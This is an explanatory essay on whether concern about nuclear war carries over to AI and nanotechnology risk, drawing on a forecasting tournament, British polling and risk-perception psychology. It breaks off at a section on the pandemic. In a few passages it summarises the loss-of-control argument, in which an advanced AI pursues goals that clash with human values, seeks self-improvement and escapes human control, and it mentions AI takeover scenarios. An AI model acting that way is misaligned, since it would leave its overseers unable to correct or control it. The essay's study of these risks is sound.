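# Does concern about nuclear war carry over to AI and nanotechnology?

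## What it would mean for nuclear concern to carry over

Since 1945 people have lived with the possibility of a nuclear war that could kill a large part of humanity. Researchers have since identified other technologies that might end civilisation, including advanced AI (AI systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work) and molecular nanotechnology (proposed machines that build objects atom by atom). Some people who campaign about these newer hazards hope that taking nuclear war seriously makes it easier for someone to take AI and nanotechnology seriously too.

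That hope is a claim about carry-over, which happens when a change in attention to or concern about one hazard causes a change in the same direction for another. Because the claim is about what people think and do, it could be false even if the three hazards were equally dangerous.

Specialists do group nuclear war, AI and nanotechnology together. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used that term for threats that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Among sudden routes to extinction, he ranked deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second and badly programmed superintelligence fourth, though he offered the order only as a basis for discussion. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death short of human extinction. The organisers of one forecasting tournament for specialists and superforecasters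 (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts) defined catastrophe as more than 10% of humans dying within five years.

### The three hazards

Of the three technologies, only nuclear weapons have already killed people in the way the warnings describe. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki had killed more than 210,000 people by the end of 1945. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles. For people far from any target, the main danger is smoke. Soot from burning cities could rise into the upper atmosphere and block sunlight for years, causing harvests to fail. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of the field, cites one modelling team's estimate that over 5 billion people could die after a war between Russia and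 the United States, and another team's prediction of less soot and milder effects. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) traces the steps from detonation to famine and concludes that each step adds uncertainty. Nuclear war is plainly a catastrophic risk, but whether it is an existential one is debatable, because extinction would probably have to come indirectly, through years of scarcity.

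*How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) distinguishes three arguments: loss of control, an arms race, and the use of AI in weapons. According to the control argument, engineers could build a system with a decisive advantage over human intelligence, and people might then be unable to control it. A system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so its goals could clash with human values. Almost any goal also gives a system reason to pursue certain intermediate ones, such as improving itself, and some of these would work against human interests. The conclusion is only that people could build a system that threatens humanity, and critics dispute the steps. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for instance, has speculated that growing complexity limits how far any intelligence can advance. Researchers also disagree about the odds. ÓhÉigeartaigh and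 Higgins report a survey of 2,778 AI authors in which between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or an equally bad outcome.

Molecular nanotechnology is still a proposal, distinct from the nanoscale materials already on sale. Bostrom argued that its mature form would let people build bacterium-sized robots that copy themselves and feed on organic matter. Someone malicious could release them, and they might consume or poison the biosphere. He thought an accidental release (the "gray goo" scenario) was less worrying because engineers could design against it. He compared nanotechnology unfavourably with nuclear weapons because building replicators would not require the rare isotopes or large plants, which inspectors can find, that a bomb-maker needs.

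### Two senses of "accept"

The question "Do people who accept the possibility of nuclear apocalypse also accept the risks of AI?" is ambiguous, because "accept" can mean "acknowledge" or "tolerate". Someone who acknowledges a risk believes the danger is real, while someone who tolerates it is willing to live with it, usually for some benefit.

The Health and Safety Executive's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which explained to the public how British regulators judged reactors, defines tolerating a risk as living with it to secure certain benefits, in the confidence that someone is controlling it properly. People who tolerate a risk in this sense do not think it negligible, and they want it reduced further where possible. The regulators called a risk "acceptable" only if people would take it "pretty well as it is". Their definition of tolerating was meant for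 power stations, but it is also useful for weapons because it makes clear that tolerating a danger includes acknowledging it.

A man might believe that a nuclear war could kill billions, but think deterrence has kept the peace and not be troubled by it. If his acknowledgement of the danger carries over to AI, he will believe the warnings about AI. If his tolerance carries over as well, he will also decide that society can live with this danger too, for the sake of the medicines and economic growth. An advocate would count his belief in the warnings as a success, but he might not vote her way if he also tolerates the danger.

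Someone may also live with nuclear weapons without tolerating them as the regulators define it. She may see no benefit in the weapons and have no faith in the controls, but put up with them because she can think of nothing to do. "Resignation" seems a better word for this. The Health and Safety Executive made the related point that individuals do not bear society-wide risks of this kind voluntarily. Resigned and tolerant people would look the same in a poll that records only whether people protest, but they might respond very differently to a new danger that they thought they could still prevent.

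### What studies of concern measure

"Concern" also has several meanings. Attention is how much people think, talk, read or write about a hazard. Worry is how anxious they say they are about it, and it can stay high when attention falls. Researchers also ask people how probable they think a disaster is, where they rank it among the country's problems, and which policies they would support. Action includes giving money, joining a group or changing careers.

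Ordinary people can worry about nuclear war while seldom thinking about it or acting on it. The psychologist Susan Fiske, in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, reviewed the data on American adults and found a gap between their beliefs about how horrific a nuclear war would be and their rather slight emotional and practical response. The Institute of Medicine's *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986) compares the average American facing the possibility of nuclear war to a woman who has cancer and believes she can do nothing to change her odds. If someone asks, she reports fear and worry, and she would certainly prefer an effective treatment to none. But she seldom thinks about it, joins no organisation, and goes on with her normal life. She would score high on a questionnaire about worry but close to zero on attention and action.

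A finding about carry-over applies only to what was measured. If a campaign gets a woman who fears nuclear war but does nothing about it to report as much fear of AI, she may do nothing about AI either.

### Why a correlation is not enough

A poll could find that people who worry more about nuclear war also worry more about AI, even if no concern carries over from one to the other. Suppose a person's concern about nuclear war is *N* = *D* + *n* and her concern about AI is *A* = *D* + *a*. Here *D* is her general risk disposition, meaning her tendency to rate all hazards high or low, while *n* and *a* are her separate reactions to each hazard, unrelated to *D* and to each other. If *D* accounts for 40% of the variation in each of *N* and *A*, the correlation between them is 0.4. Yet if a crisis raised *n* for everyone, concern about nuclear war would rise and concern about AI would not change.

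A correlation can suggest that concern spreads from one threat to another while an experiment suggests the opposite. In April 2020, for *Credible Threat*, Ann Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 3,203 American internet users to short surveys about either the coronavirus or climate change. Of these, 800 people, 400 from each survey, also ticked which of six research policies they supported, three for each threat. People who backed more pandemic policies tended to back more climate policies, with a correlation of 0.407 after adjusting for political orientation, which looks like concern spreading. But people who had just answered questions about the pandemic backed an average of 0.61 climate policies, compared with 1.00 among those who had just answered questions about the climate, which looks like one threat crowding out the other.

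Both results can be true, because the correlation compares people with one another, while the experiment compares similar people whose attention researchers directed to different threats. Both also have weaknesses. People who tick many items on a tick-all-that-apply list will produce a positive correlation whatever they think about the two threats. In the experiment, nobody answered questions on a neutral topic, so the gap might come entirely from the climate questions raising support for climate policy, without the pandemic questions lowering it. Bostrom and colleagues wrote that they lacked the data over time needed to test the rival hypotheses. The surveys included neither nuclear weapons nor AI, so their lesson for those hazards is about method.

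To test carry-over properly, researchers would raise concern about nuclear war in some people but not others, ideally assigned at random, and give the comparison group a neutral film or article. They would check that nuclear concern had risen, then measure concern about AI in both groups. They would also ask about unrelated hazards, to see whether any effect was specific to AI, and repeat the questions weeks later. Where random assignment is impossible, a sudden nuclear crisis might serve instead, provided someone had surveyed the same people beforehand and could separate the effect of the crisis from that of other news. Even a good experiment would test only the effect of a single exposure to nuclear fear, which may differ greatly from the effect of growing up under the threat of nuclear war.

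### Six routes and what each predicts

Concern about nuclear war could be linked to concern about AI or nanotechnology in several ways. In some, people who worry more about nuclear war would also worry more about these technologies, while in others they would worry less.

| Route | How it would work | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| General risk disposition | Some people rate all hazards high, others rate all hazards low | People who fear nuclear war also fear AI, nanotechnology and much else, but fresh alarm about nuclear war leaves their view of AI unchanged |
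| Spread of fear (affect generalisation) | A bad mood caused by one event colours judgments of unrelated risks | A nuclear crisis raises concern about AI, and about unrelated hazards, until the mood passes |
| Competition (finite pool of worry, finite pool of attention) | More worry about one threat, or more attention to it, leaves less for others | A nuclear crisis lowers worry about AI, or lowers attention to AI while worry holds steady |
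| Comparison with nuclear weapons | People judge a new technology by its likeness to the bomb | Concern about AI rises where the likeness convinces people and falls where the differences strike them |
| Learned tolerance | Decades without nuclear war teach people that they can live with such dangers | People believe the warnings about AI and still feel little need for costly precautions |
| People and institutions that change subject | Scientists, funders and officials take their skills and money to a new hazard | Expert and official work on AI grows, whether or not public opinion moves |

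Advocates hope that public concern about nuclear war will carry over to AI and nanotechnology. That would happen only if fear of nuclear war spread to these technologies or if people compared them with nuclear weapons. If some people are simply disposed to worry about such threats in general, advocates would still have a ready audience, but concern about nuclear war would not have created it.

Suppose a woman collected signatures in 1982 for the nuclear freeze, the American campaign for a mutual halt to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Today a friend explains the case for AI risk to her, and she is alarmed.

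Her alarm alone tells us very little about whether her concern about nuclear war carried over. She may find most hazards alarming, and that temperament could explain both her support for the nuclear freeze and her agreement with her friend. Asking her about pesticides and flying would help test this. Or the conversation may have taken place during a week of nuclear threats on the news, and her dread spilled over. If so, she should be calmer in a second conversation a month later. The same news could instead have left her less able to worry about another catastrophe. She might also tell a pollster that AI frightens her but never open the article her friend sent, which would mean that she was paying attention to other things but was still as worried as before.

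If someone worried about nuclear war reasons by comparison, her response to AI may depend on which argument she hears. She knows about arms races, so the argument that rival states are rushing to build a dangerous technology will sound familiar. The control problem may not, because a warhead has no goals of its own. Vold and Harris single out this problem as a kind of existential risk that is new with AI. She could therefore favour a freeze on AI but think the talk of runaway superintelligence silly. Nanotechnology raises a different difficulty, which is verification. If Bostrom was right that replicators need no rare isotopes or large plants, inspectors checking a freeze on them would have very little to count.

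Her own history could also make her either more or less inclined to campaign about AI. More than forty years have passed since she collected those signatures, and the war she feared has not come. She might conclude that people can live with terrible weapons after all, which would make her more tolerant of AI, or that campaigns like hers helped to prevent the war, which would lead her to campaign again. She might also bring an AI group her old contacts and her knowledge of how to run a petition, and be more use to it than an equally worried neighbour who has never organised anything.

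That last possibility is a reason to be cautious about using veterans as evidence. A veteran acted on her fear of nuclear war, which the woman in the cancer portrait never did. Her response to AI would be a fair guide to whom an AI campaign could recruit, but a poor one to what the rest of the public will do.

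## Whether the people who fear nuclear war also fear AI

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants who gave a higher probability to nuclear disaster also tended to give a higher one to AI disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict events, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. It is harder to tell whether the two fears are linked among the general public, because pollsters have asked people to name a few likely causes of human extinction, and answers in that form can hide a link.

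### The tournament

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, some of whom specialised in AI or nuclear weapons and others in different subjects. They made their own forecasts, then worked in teams to compare, debate and revise them. The organisers awarded prizes for good written reasons. Because they could not pay participants in 2022 for accurate forecasts about 2100, they used reciprocal scoring for long-range questions. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and scored well if those predictions were close.

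The organisers set the threshold for catastrophe at the death of 10% of humanity and counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction. The institute published the final nuclear forecasts, and Rose Hadshar published the AI ones with the institute's staff.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Nuclear catastrophe | AI catastrophe | Nuclear extinction | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 4% | 2.13% | 0.074% | 0.38% |
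| Specialists in the hazard | 8% | 12% | 0.55% | 3% |

The bottom row combines 13 specialists in nuclear weapons with about 30 in AI, so it does not show what either group thought about the other's subject. Experts from outside the nuclear field put the chance of nuclear extinction at 0.19%, and specialists in general existential risk put it at 0.7%. In a separate survey of 478 members of the public, the median answer was 2%.

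The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also gave, on average, higher estimates for nuclear weapons and for biological risks. Medians alone don't show whether the same people worry about both hazards. The institute described the estimates as highly correlated across topics but gave no coefficient in the announcement. A coefficient would help an advocate decide whom to approach, because a correlation of 0.5 would mean something quite different from one of 0.8.

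The forecasts are also old. Participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so the AI forecasts reflect what they thought before most of them had used a chatbot.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in a tournament that covered both nuclear war and AI, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. This is a reason to doubt that thinking hard about nuclear war will by itself make sceptics take AI risk more seriously. However, it is weak evidence on whether concern carries over, because the tournament had no comparison group.

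### Agreeing on the ratio, or not

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

The specialists' estimates of the probability of extinction were seven or eight times the superforecasters' for both hazards. But the two groups nearly agreed on the ratio between the hazards. Going by the medians, superforecasters considered AI 5.1 times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, and specialists considered it 5.5 times as likely. This pattern would be expected if the specialists were more pessimistic about everything.

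The philosopher Toby Ord does not fit the pattern, because his estimate of the risk from nuclear war is much lower than his estimate for AI would suggest. In *The Precipice* (2020) he put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at 10% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war. Hadshar wrote that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between risks, but the figures in her table do not support this for AI and nuclear war. Ord's nuclear estimate is close to the superforecasters' and well below the nuclear specialists', while his AI estimate is 26 times the superforecasters'. Part of the gap may come from definitions. Ord counts any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so an AI takeover that left millions of people alive could count for him but would not count as extinction in the tournament.

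Beliefs about timing also separate the two hazards. Nuclear weapons already exist, but forecasters in 2022 had to judge whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive at all. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to do human work cheaply, or to transform the world to a comparable degree, had arrived by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% for AI extinction among the same people without it, though the two questions were worded slightly differently. So some of their lack of concern about AI came from doubt that the technology would arrive in time, and a person can hold that doubt while taking nuclear war very seriously.

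Superforecasters gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid existential risks, even though they thought nuclear catastrophe was more likely. They put nuclear risk ahead of AI only once, when they were asked, in the survey after the tournament, to divide $50 billion in an imagined world that spent nothing on such risks. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as more neglected. Someone can therefore fear nuclear war more and still think the next donation should go to AI.

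### A formula for general pessimism

The simplest explanation of the correlation is a general risk disposition, which the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg studied under the name of general risk sensitivity. Since forecasters disagree by factors of ten or a thousand, it is easiest to write it in logarithms, with a term added for the hazard itself:

log(estimate) = *D* + *h* + *r*

Here *D* is the person's disposition, as before, *h* is the typical level for the hazard, and *r* is the remainder, her separate reaction to that hazard. A forecaster with a high *D* multiplies every estimate by the same factor. Call her estimate for AI *A* and her estimate for nuclear war *N*. Then

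log *A* = *D* + *h*(AI) + *r*(AI)

log *N* = *D* + *h*(nuclear) + *r*(nuclear)

Suppose the remainders are unrelated to *D* and to each other. The hazard terms are the same for everyone, so they create no differences between people. The only thing that *A* and *N* share is *D*, which means that their covariance equals the variance of *D*, and

correlation = variance of *D* / (standard deviation of log *A* × standard deviation of log *N*)

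Because *h* has dropped out, the correlation does not depend on whether the typical forecaster thinks AI is more or less dangerous than nuclear war, or by how much.

The tournament data can supply most of the numbers for an example. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) converts the participants' forecasts into annual probabilities and compares the 95th percentile with the 5th. The 95th percentile was about 489,000 times the 5th for AI extinction and about 5,760 times for nuclear extinction. If the logarithms of the forecasts follow a bell curve, these ratios imply standard deviations of about 1.7 powers of ten for AI and 1.1 for nuclear war. Grilo's medians for all participants together work out at roughly 1% for AI extinction by 2100 and 0.1% for nuclear extinction.

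The remaining number, a standard deviation of one power of ten for *D*, is invented. With that value, the correlation is 1 / (1.7 × 1.1), or about 0.53.

In this example, a forecaster one standard deviation more pessimistic than average, with no special views on either hazard, would give 10% for AI and 1% for nuclear war. A similar forecaster one standard deviation more optimistic than average would give 0.1% and 0.01%. Both put the AI risk at ten times the nuclear risk, but a sample of people like them would show a strong correlation between the two estimates.

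A correlation of 0.53 predicts individual estimates poorly. If a forecaster puts the chance of nuclear extinction at 0.01%, a tenth of the typical figure, the best guess for her AI estimate is about 0.15%. But about two thirds of forecasters like her would give AI estimates between 0.005% and 4%, a range that includes both AI sceptics and people alarmed about AI.

With these spreads, the formula cannot give a correlation much above 0.65, because *D* cannot vary more than the nuclear estimates do. If the true correlation were higher, pessimism would have to raise people's AI estimates more than their nuclear ones. That would make some sense, since forecasters can use decades of experience with nuclear weapons to limit their guesses and have nothing comparable for advanced AI.

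If fear of nuclear war comes from a general disposition to worry, people who fear it should also tend to fear pandemics and asteroids. The institute reported that concern was correlated across topics and mentioned biological risks alongside AI and nuclear weapons, as we would expect. If there were a special link between concern about nuclear weapons and concern about AI, the two would correlate more strongly with each other than with concern about other hazards. The announcement doesn't report such a difference.

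### Other ways to get the same correlation

Besides temperament, *D* includes anything else that raises or lowers all of a person's answers, such as the way she uses numbers.

In the tournament organisers' survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% when people gave a percentage, but one in 15 million when they gave odds and saw examples of very rare events for comparison. Hardly anybody could have believed both figures, so many people probably had a vague sense that extinction was improbable and took a number from the scale they were given. People tend to think of numbers between 1 and 99 when asked for a percentage, and of lotteries when asked for "one in...". Because the format and the examples changed together, it is hard to tell which had the larger effect.

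If two people both think nuclear extinction and AI extinction extremely unlikely, but one writes "1%" for each and the other writes "0.0001%", their answers would contribute to a positive correlation even though they feel the same about both dangers. Some tournament participants may have done something similar. Grilo counted ten forecasts of exactly zero among 161 for nuclear extinction and seven among 163 for AI extinction, most of them from superforecasters. He supposes these people meant "astronomically low".

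An employee of the institute, commenting under its announcement in a personal capacity, thought that the format had swayed participants less than the public, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. This is plausible, but as another commenter replied, an effect of a millionfold leaves a lot of room for "less". Karger and colleagues provide better evidence against a pure number habit. They found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. A person who simply writes large numbers should do so for next year as well as for 2100. (Short-range questions do offer more facts to lean on, so the habit might show less there.)

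Recruitment could also have inflated the correlation. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. If attendees were more worried than other participants about both hazards, combining attendees and non-attendees would produce a correlation even if there were none within either group.

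Those percentages imply that about a quarter of all participants had been to a meetup. If these attendees gave estimates ten times as high as everyone else's for both AI and nuclear war, that difference alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.1, given the spreads that Grilo found. To produce a correlation of 0.5, their estimates would have to be about 200 times as high for both. That seems very unlikely for nuclear war, especially if they took their numbers from Ord, whose nuclear estimate is fairly low. Recruitment probably explains the specialists' high AI estimates better than it explains the correlation.

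Dropouts are harder to assess. About half of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter on the announcement argued that an expert willing to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers is probably unusually open to strange ideas, and that anxious people may see the whole world as dangerous. The commenter suggested giving participants a personality test, which would be an easy way to find out whether *D* reflects temperament.

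A person can also be pessimistic about both hazards because the same belief bears on each. In the tournament teams' written arguments, the survival of remote populations comes up in the debates on both nuclear war and AI. Forecasters who doubted nuclear extinction pointed to people in the Arctic and on remote Pacific islands, whom nobody would target. Forecasters who doubted AI extinction said that millions of people live very remotely and that an AI would have little incentive to make the great effort needed to kill them. Someone who thinks that such survivors would keep humanity going should therefore give lower estimates for both hazards than someone who thinks they would starve. The hazards also overlap, since some teams listed nuclear weapons among the ways an AI might kill people. These shared beliefs would link the estimates even if mood and temperament had no effect. An advocate could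 use them, because someone who already believes that civilisation is fragile has accepted one step of the argument about AI.

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, saw indications of a pessimism bias among people who gave high probabilities of catastrophe. He was weighing the benefits of scientific progress against the danger of engineered pandemics and had to choose between the specialists' forecasts and the superforecasters'. He put the chance that the superforecasters were right at about three in four, partly because of this apparent bias and partly because participants who predicted other people's answers well tended to give lower estimates of risk.

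Correlated answers are weak evidence of pessimism bias, however. A group that underrates every danger would produce the same correlation as a group that overrates them all. Hadshar also pointed out that the superforecasters' advantage at predicting answers came from predicting one another's. They are a small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may have scored well because they were familiar with one another.

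Accuracy would be a better test, and some results are available. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers had become known. Superforecasters and specialists did about equally well on these short-range questions, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with how likely they thought the various long-term disasters were. So far, these results give no reason to trust pessimists more than optimists, or the reverse.

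Both specialists and superforecasters underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which specialists had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%. These results weaken one reason for fearing nuclear war but not AI, the belief that powerful AI was a long way off, though they don't prove that AI is dangerous.

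### What the British public names

The forecasters were unusual, and so was their task. Most people have probably never estimated the probability of extinction, and the experiment with odds suggests that if a pollster asked them to, their answers would reflect how the question was asked more than what they believe.

*British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) reports a survey of 1,452 adults in Great Britain, conducted for the research group Rethink Priorities between 31 July and 2 August 2024. Elsey and Moss asked respondents to type in the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without showing them a list or asking for numerical estimates. A language model sorted the answers into categories, a person checked the sorting, and Elsey and Moss weighted the results to match the adult population.

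They estimate that 58% of British adults would name climate change, 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 25% cosmic events such as asteroid strikes. Only 9% would name AI, about the same share as natural disasters. The figure for nuclear weapons may understate the fear of nuclear war, because typed answers such as "World War Three" went into a separate category for war in general. Together the two categories covered 75% of people.

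People name AI more often when they see it on a list. When the polling company YouGov showed the British public a list in 2023 and let them choose up to three causes, 55% picked nuclear war and 17% picked AI. Elsey and Moss guess that people may not think of AI unprompted but find it plausible once they see it, or may think of it but worry that typing "robots" would look silly. In either case, some people who fear nuclear war would not bring up AI themselves but would acknowledge the danger if somebody else did. In an earlier survey by the Existential Risk Observatory, which also let people answer in their own words, about 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents listed AI.

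The British totals limit how much the two groups can overlap. Even if everyone who named AI had also named nuclear weapons, they would make up only 9/42, or about 21%, of those who named nuclear weapons. So at least about 79% of the people who named nuclear weapons as a likely cause of extinction did not name AI. This is probably the most useful number in the survey for an advocate, who should not expect someone who brings up nuclear war unprompted to be thinking about AI as well.

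People who named nuclear weapons may still worry about AI even if they didn't name it, because they could give only three answers. Naming nuclear weapons left them two answers for everything else, instead of three. Suppose that concern about AI is unrelated to concern about nuclear weapons, that everyone gives exactly three answers, and that AI gets the same share of the remaining answers in both groups. For AI to reach 9% overall, about 7% of the people who named nuclear weapons would have to name it, compared with about 10.5% of the others. The three-answer limit alone would make the two concerns look negatively related. By the same reasoning, if both groups had named AI equally often, the limit would be concealing a positive link.

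The limit may have distorted another of the survey's results. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI, which surprised Elsey and Moss because the party's manifesto had not raised concerns about AI. These voters were also much less likely to name climate change, the most popular answer, and Elsey and Moss suggest that this may simply have left them room for a less obvious one.

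Elsey and Moss tried to correct for the limit in two ways. First, they took the 1,302 people who gave exactly three answers that fitted the categories and applied a centred log-ratio transformation, which re-expresses each answer relative to the person's average across all categories and so reduces the built-in negative correlation. They then measured how the transformed answers were associated. Second, they shuffled the answers 1,000 times, keeping the popularity of each cause and the number of answers per person fixed, and checked which pairs appeared together more or less often in the real data than in the shuffled data.

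Elsey and Moss found with both methods that people who named nuclear weapons were more likely to also name cosmic events. They speculate that some people think first of dramatic, tangible ends such as explosions and impacts. If they are right, imagery matters more here than technology, and AI may come to mind less readily because there is no agreed picture of how it would kill anyone. However, they warn against reading much into any of these associations, and they highlight no link between nuclear weapons and AI.

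About 130 of the respondents named AI. If the two fears were unrelated, we would expect about 43 of these people to name nuclear weapons too, given that each respondent gave three answers. Chance could shift that number by roughly five either way, so an overlap of 55 or more would have stood out. The survey could therefore have missed a weak link, but it would probably have caught a strong one, such as half of those who feared AI also naming nuclear weapons.

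The two groups' profiles do not match very well either. Men named nuclear weapons more often than women did, and people with more education named them more often than people with less. Men may also have named AI more often, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no difference, and the share naming AI did not clearly vary with education.

These results are compatible with the tournament, where the people who feared nuclear war also feared AI, because a list of three causes shows only how someone ranks the hazards. A woman who thinks climate change, nuclear war and pandemics are the most likely causes of extinction, in that order, would type the same three answers if all her estimates were ten times higher, although she would be far more frightened. In the formula, *D* raises every hazard equally, so it cancels out when she compares them. The British survey therefore could not have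 detected a general risk disposition, however strong. It could have detected a specific tie between nuclear weapons and AI, but Elsey and Moss reported none.

To learn whether the same people worry about nuclear war and AI, a pollster would have to let respondents report concern about both. Elsey and Moss recommend showing respondents a fixed list and having them rate every risk on it. The pollster could then count how many of the people who rate nuclear war a serious threat say the same of AI. The list should also include volcanoes. If people who fear nuclear war rated both AI and volcanoes higher than the average respondent did, and by the same amount, an advocate for AI safety would have no reason to mention nuclear war to them.

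## Whether worry about one hazard raises or lowers worry about others

Psychologists have two opposed ideas about how a new scare about one risk affects worry about others. One is that the fear spreads to everything else a person might be afraid of. The other is that people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying more about one risk makes them worry less about others. A poll in which people rated every risk would not show which of these happens, only whether those who fear nuclear war also fear AI.

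Research on other hazards gives some support both to the idea that worry about one hazard raises worry about others and to the idea that it lowers it. A bad mood raises people's estimates of dangers that have nothing to do with its cause, at least for a few minutes. In 2020 the pandemic led people to talk less about climate change, but they stayed about as worried about it as before. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with nuclear war and AI.

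### A sad story and eighteen causes of death

Johnson and Tversky (1983), in *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk*, studied how reading about one death affects a person's estimates of other dangers. They distinguished four possible outcomes. Suppose a woman reads about someone dying of leukaemia. She might change none of her estimates, which would be the right response because one death is almost no evidence of how often people die of anything. She might raise her estimate for leukaemia alone (a local effect). She might also raise it for similar diseases such as stomach cancer, but not for plane crashes (an effect graded by similarity). Or she might raise her estimates for everything (a global effect).

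The first experiment had 72 subjects. Each reader got one newspaper-style story about a single death, supposedly for a study of newspaper reporting. The subjects then filled out a seemingly unrelated questionnaire, estimating how often people die from each of 18 causes. Those who had read about a death gave estimates 74% higher than a control group's, and the increase did not depend on how closely a cause resembled the one in the story.

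The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Affect and the Perception of Risk* (Tversky and Johnson, 1981), an earlier summary of the same research, put the rise at about 40% across the first two studies. Guesses about death tolls vary enormously, so a few extreme answers or a different way of averaging could explain the difference between the two reports.

A later experiment included questions about misfortunes that kill nobody, such as bankruptcy and divorce. Some subjects read a story in which a series of unhappy things happened to the main character, with no mention of death or danger. This story raised estimates almost exactly as much as the stories about deaths had, and estimates of divorce and bankruptcy rose too. A happy story lowered estimates by about as much. The readers' mood seems to have produced the change, since the unhappy story and the stories about deaths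 had little else in common.

There seems to be no published direct replication of Johnson and Tversky's result, but similar findings are common. *All Negative Moods are Not equal* treats it as well established that a bad mood makes judgments more negative, and cites five studies besides theirs. *Risky therefore not beneficial* (2021) reports two large studies that replicated a related result, that people who judge a technology risky tend to judge it less beneficial. That link sometimes depended on a mood unrelated to the technology.

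Other experiments suggest that feelings affect judgments of risk more selectively than Johnson and Tversky thought. *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood* reports four studies in which sadness and anger, though both unpleasant, each raised estimates of likelihood mainly for events that matched that emotion. The studies also indicate that people sometimes treated their mood as information about the world. Someone who knows she is on edge because of the evening news might therefore discount the feeling when she thinks about something else.

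If emotions work this selectively, the effect of a nuclear crisis on other worries depends on which emotion it arouses. Someone frightened by a missile alert might be more likely to believe in other frightening things, such as an AI that nobody can switch off. If they are mainly angry with the leader who made the threats, they might be more likely to believe that AI companies are behaving recklessly. This is a guess, since none of these experiments involved AI.

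### From everyday deaths to an unprecedented one

Suppose a nuclear scare raised people's estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 74%, as much as the stories raised estimates for the 18 causes of death. Someone who had put the chance at 1% would now put it at 1.74%. In the powers of ten used earlier for the tournament forecasts, that is a change of 0.24, or about a seventh of the standard deviation among forecasters, which was about 1.7. An estimate of zero would not change.

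Judging whether an AI could wipe out humanity also differs from estimating deaths from leukaemia. Everyone knows that people die of leukaemia, so the subjects only had to guess how many, and a mood can easily change a guess. The question about AI depends on an argument about goals and control, which a bad mood does not provide. A bad mood might make someone more willing to listen to that argument, but Johnson and Tversky did not test this.

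Mood may well have more influence on numerical estimates of AI risk, because people have so little to anchor them. The public's estimates of extinction risk shifted enormously when the tournament organisers changed the answer format, so mood could also have a strong effect. But the estimates would then change without much change in what people believed about AI.

A mood that raises every risk estimate does little to help someone campaigning about one hazard. If a nuclear crisis makes AI, divorce and tornadoes all seem likelier, AI ranks no higher in the competition for money and votes. The subjects also gave their estimates soon after reading a sad newspaper story, and someone who has lived with the bomb for fifty years does not stay in that mood the whole time.

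### Two finite pools

The opposing hypothesis grew out of work on how people cope with bad events. Linville and Fischer (1991), in *Preferences for Separating or Combining Events*, found that people would rather have two losses on different days than on the same day. They explained this by proposing that each person has a limited capacity to absorb bad news, which needs time to recover. The psychologist Elke Weber applied a similar idea, which became known as the finite pool of worry, to the environment in 1997 and again in a 2006 article on why global warming does not scare people.

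Some of the early evidence that worry about one hazard lowers worry about others came from farmers in Argentina, who worried less about politics as they worried more about the climate. But it would be extremely hard to test properly whether a person's total worry stays the same. Marasco and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern* that researchers would have to measure the person's worry about everything, over time. In practice, researchers test the weaker claim that when one worry rises, some other worry falls.

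A finite pool of attention is more plausible than a finite pool of worry, because newspapers have limited space and people have limited time. The idea has roots in research on agenda-setting, the influence of news coverage on which issues people consider important. In 1972 McCombs and Shaw reported that the issues voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, thought important closely matched those the news had covered during the 1968 presidential campaign. In 1988 the sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk argued that newspapers, legislatures and other public arenas can carry only a limited number of social problems at once, so problems compete for places. This research does not imply that people stop fearing something when their newspaper stops covering it.

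### What the pandemic did to concern about climate change

COVID-19 was close to an experiment because it caused a huge, sudden new worry after several teams had asked people about older ones.

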